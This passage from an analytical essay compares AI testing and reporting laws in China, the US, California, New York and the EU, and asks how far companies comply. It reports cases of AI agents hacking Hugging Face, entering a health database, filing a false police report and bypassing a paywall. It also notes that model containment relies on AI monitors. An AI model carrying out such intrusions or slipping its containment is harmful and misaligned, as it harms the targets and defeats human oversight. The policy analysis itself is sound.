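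The limit on refusals is a good idea that Western legislators haven't copied. A filter can easily pass a safety test by blocking too much, as Calder's virus filter did when it blocked 200 harmless questions. A Chinese company can't pass that way, because the standard also requires it to test questions the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics.

The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Companies can use a simpler local registration for products built on a model already on file, and had done so for several hundred products. The regulator doesn't publish how many services should have filed, so China's compliance rate is unknown, as is New York City's.

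But it is much easier to catch a Chinese service that hasn't filed. Providers have to display the name and filing number of the model they use, so an official or an app store can look for the number. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the measures took effect. Officials in Chongqing have ordered websites to stop offering chatbots without an assessment. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI abuse, the regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. Some had skipped registration, while others had broken different rules, for instance by offering to undress people in photos.

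The tests mostly measure the content of a model's answers and very little of what the model could help somebody do. The 31 risks include incitement to subvert the state, false information and insults to other people. The 2024 standard tells companies to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make biological weapons, but it gives no test questions or pass marks for these risks. A 90% pass rate would be too low for them, since a model that helped someone make a nerve agent one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

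Some Chinese researchers want to fill that gap. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the study *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) for the World Internet Conference, and its contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The study doesn't represent any government's position.

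China's system is also the best evidence for people who fear that testing will restrict users. A historian who asks a Chinese chatbot about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 will usually get a refusal, as she will from every competitor, because they all have to pass the same kind of test. The restriction comes from what officials put in the test, so the same procedure with questions about growing viruses instead would not keep her from getting an answer.

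China also combines mandatory testing with prohibitions on use. The interim measures apply their content rules to both users and providers of AI services, and providers must act against users who break the law. China enforces the testing duty by keeping services off the market, which doesn't require officials to catch any user.

### A federal reporting rule that lasted a year

The United States briefly required AI developers to report their safety tests to the government. The main 90-day goal of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was to make developers share important information with the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defense. In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, Boak (2024) reported in January 2024 that the administration was about to start requiring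 these reports.

The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted. Developers had to report their red-teaming results but didn't have to meet a common standard. The companies had agreed on categories of tests, Boak wrote, and NIST was to develop a uniform framework later. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before the public got them. Officials couldn't establish that from whatever tests each company had chosen to run, though the reports could alert them to a result the company found worrying.

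Commerce ran a pilot survey in 2024 and that September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies. It never published how many companies answered the survey or what they said, and no company is known to have been penalized. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule.

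The duty was in force too briefly to show whether developers would have obeyed it for long. Its short duration does show how fragile a duty is when it depends on one president's order, since Calder could have kept quiet and waited for the next election.

### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers send to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) are confidential, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

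Nobody outside the government can therefore say how many reports the office received in the law's first year. The office will publish its first anonymized summary of incidents in January 2027 at the earliest, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The leading developers have published their frameworks, which are easier to check.

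The first public accusation came within six weeks. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the special safeguards called for in the company's own framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the company's first to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The safeguards for that level are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

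OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work by itself for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it relied on substitutes because it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove its claim, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had topped the rankings for completing tasks without help.

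To settle the dispute, a court would have to interpret a document OpenAI wrote, using a measurement OpenAI admits it can't yet make properly. This is a real case of Calder's choice between a firm promise and a vague one. OpenAI's reading could be right, but it gave itself the benefit of the doubt by explaining what its ambiguous promise meant in the same safety report that announced the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

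The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, there were no publicly known penalties under SB 53 against OpenAI or anyone else.

The law's second difficulty appeared in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing in the state legislature on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). This appears to be because nobody was hurt. The public learned about the attack from OpenAI and outside investigators. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that the governor vetoed, said it was a mistake for the law not to cover such an attack.

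In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Companies rarely ask for tighter rules weeks after going unpunished under the existing ones. The request may be sincere, or OpenAI may have expected tighter rules anyway and wanted a say in them. Its competitors would also have to follow them.

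Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI relies on laws older than SB 53. These suit his accusations better because they let him challenge how OpenAI ran its tests, whatever its framework promised, and seek a court order to change its testing. SB 53 might still become part of the case, because a breach of another statute can count as unfair competition. Bonta said that "whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple" and that nobody should build or test dangerous things without safeguards (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

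SB 53 barely addresses how a developer should contain a model while testing it. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies mostly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or just instruct the models to behave, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). A company could describe that arrangement in its framework, follow it and comply with the law.

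Four advocacy groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that month. They too relied on the unfair competition law, since only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly got into an Australian government health database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. If these accounts are accurate, they were serious intrusions, but a developer would have to report them to California as a loss of control only if somebody was hurt.

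### New York prepares to test models itself

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no compliance record yet. The state also plans to do some testing of its own. In November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul said the stakes are too high "to simply take AI companies at ..." and announced a research center at Binghamton University that will train safety experts and run what her office calls "independent" tests of frontier systems (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*).

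CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) lists some of the questions the center will examine, including whether people can manipulate a system, whether it can produce dangerous results and whether it compromises privacy.

The center has $55 million, and more than 80 researchers from across the state will contribute to its work. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and the state and its university system are investing $25 million, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), which quotes Politico's report. Spread over five years, the money would come to $11 million a year, about as much as CAISI has. None of the announced money comes from an AI developer, so the center wouldn't lose a customer by publishing a harsh result.

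Researchers at Binghamton may find access to models harder to get than money. They can test any model the public can use, and they can download an open-weight model and test it without its safeguards. To test a closed model before release, they need the developer's help, whether the developer gives it voluntarily or because a law requires it. Hochul's office hopes that the center's researchers will scrutinize the safety frameworks that developers submit under the RAISE Act. That could help with the weakness in California's first year. If a framework were ambiguous about when safeguards apply, a researcher could ask about it before the company released a model.

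### Europe's duties and its late start on enforcement

Since August 2, 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce systemic risks. For the first year, the European Commission couldn't fine developers who didn't comply. Models already on the market when the requirement took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

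Twenty-six companies had signed the code of practice by the time the duties began, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to obey Article 55 and show in some other way that they do.

A company can sign the code without complying with the law, and the Commission hasn't published how many companies comply. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the Commission, which can read much more of them than the public can. Mistral's F from the Future of Life Institute, for instance, reflects how little the company had published, so it isn't evidence of whether Mistral broke European law.

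The Commission's powers to investigate and fine took effect in August 2026, and by mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI's report on the RubyGems incident is missing. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies before the end of the month. The Commission had not announced any fines by that date.

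The Commission's first known inquiries followed accidents that had already become public, and nobody yet knows whether it can discover a skipped or careless test when nothing has gone wrong. Four months is little time to judge a regulator, though, and European investigations of large companies often take years.

In 2026, Europe also amended the AI Act to postpone testing duties that had not yet begun, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties apply to systems the Act treats as *high-risk* because of what people use them for, such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers will have to test these systems and show that they meet the Act's requirements before selling them.

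| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Without them, a company that sold hiring software couldn't have known exactly what its tests had to show, and an official couldn't easily have proved that the company had failed. The delay seems reasonable on those grounds, though it rewards governments and companies that were slow to write the standards.

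It also gives sellers a reason to hurry. According to Cooley, a company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without the additional duties, unless it significantly changes the design. If Calder launches a hiring tool in November 2027, it can avoid the testing duty for years by not making significant design changes, whereas if it waits until January, it has to test first. A buyer might end up with the older, untested tool because improving it would be expensive.

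### Which duties companies obeyed

| Duty | What companies must test | Who checks | How many complied | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Hiring tools, for bias | An auditor, then a city department | 18 of 391 employers posted an audit, but the number covered is unknown | The city found one apparent breach among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 possible ones |
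| Filing system (China) | Public AI services, mostly for forbidden content | The company or its assessor, then the internet regulator | More than 600 services by November 2025, but the number covered is unknown | Orders to stop, and removal from app stores |
| Defense Production Act reports (US, 2024) | Nothing specific, but they had to report the tests they ran | The Commerce Department | Never published | No penalty known before the order was revoked |
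| SB 53 (California) | Whatever their own frameworks require | The attorney general | Unknown, since the reports are confidential | One public accusation and no known penalty |
| Article 55 (EU) | The most powerful models, for systemic risks | The European Commission | Unknown, though 26 companies signed the code | Investigations in preparation and no fine |

The clearest difference is whether outsiders can tell that the law applies to a company. Every public chatbot in China needs a filing number, so one without a number is suspicious. A New York employer with no audit on its website may not need one, because the requirement depends on how much weight its recruiters give a score, which outsiders can't see. The city could have fixed much of this by making every large employer declare whether it uses hiring software and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. A false declaration would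 then be a breach that an inspector could prove.

A California law requires a few companies to publish frameworks and to follow them. The two duties are useful to compare because they carry the same maximum fine. The companies have published frameworks, since anyone would notice a missing one. Whether they follow them is already in dispute, and one company is accused of breaking the framework it wrote.

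Services that skip China's filing also can't earn much, because app stores won't carry them, whereas a New York employer can still hire with an unaudited tool. The filing system probably isn't the only reason companies comply, since the Chinese government has many other ways to punish a company that defies it. A democracy that copied the procedure might get less compliance. Still, checking for a filing number doesn't depend on those other powers, and a clearance law such as the MONITOR Act would make such a check possible in the United States.

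High compliance doesn't protect the public from the dangers that worry most supporters of testing. The most widely used system mainly tests for forbidden speech, while the laws that deal with catastrophic risk have the least evidence of compliance. This is partly because officials can count refusals with a list of questions and a pass mark, but have no agreed way to score how much a model helps with a pathogen. Qiao and colleagues found similar gaps in 24 countries up to August 2026. Most had set up institutions to govern AI but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying compliance, and fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents.
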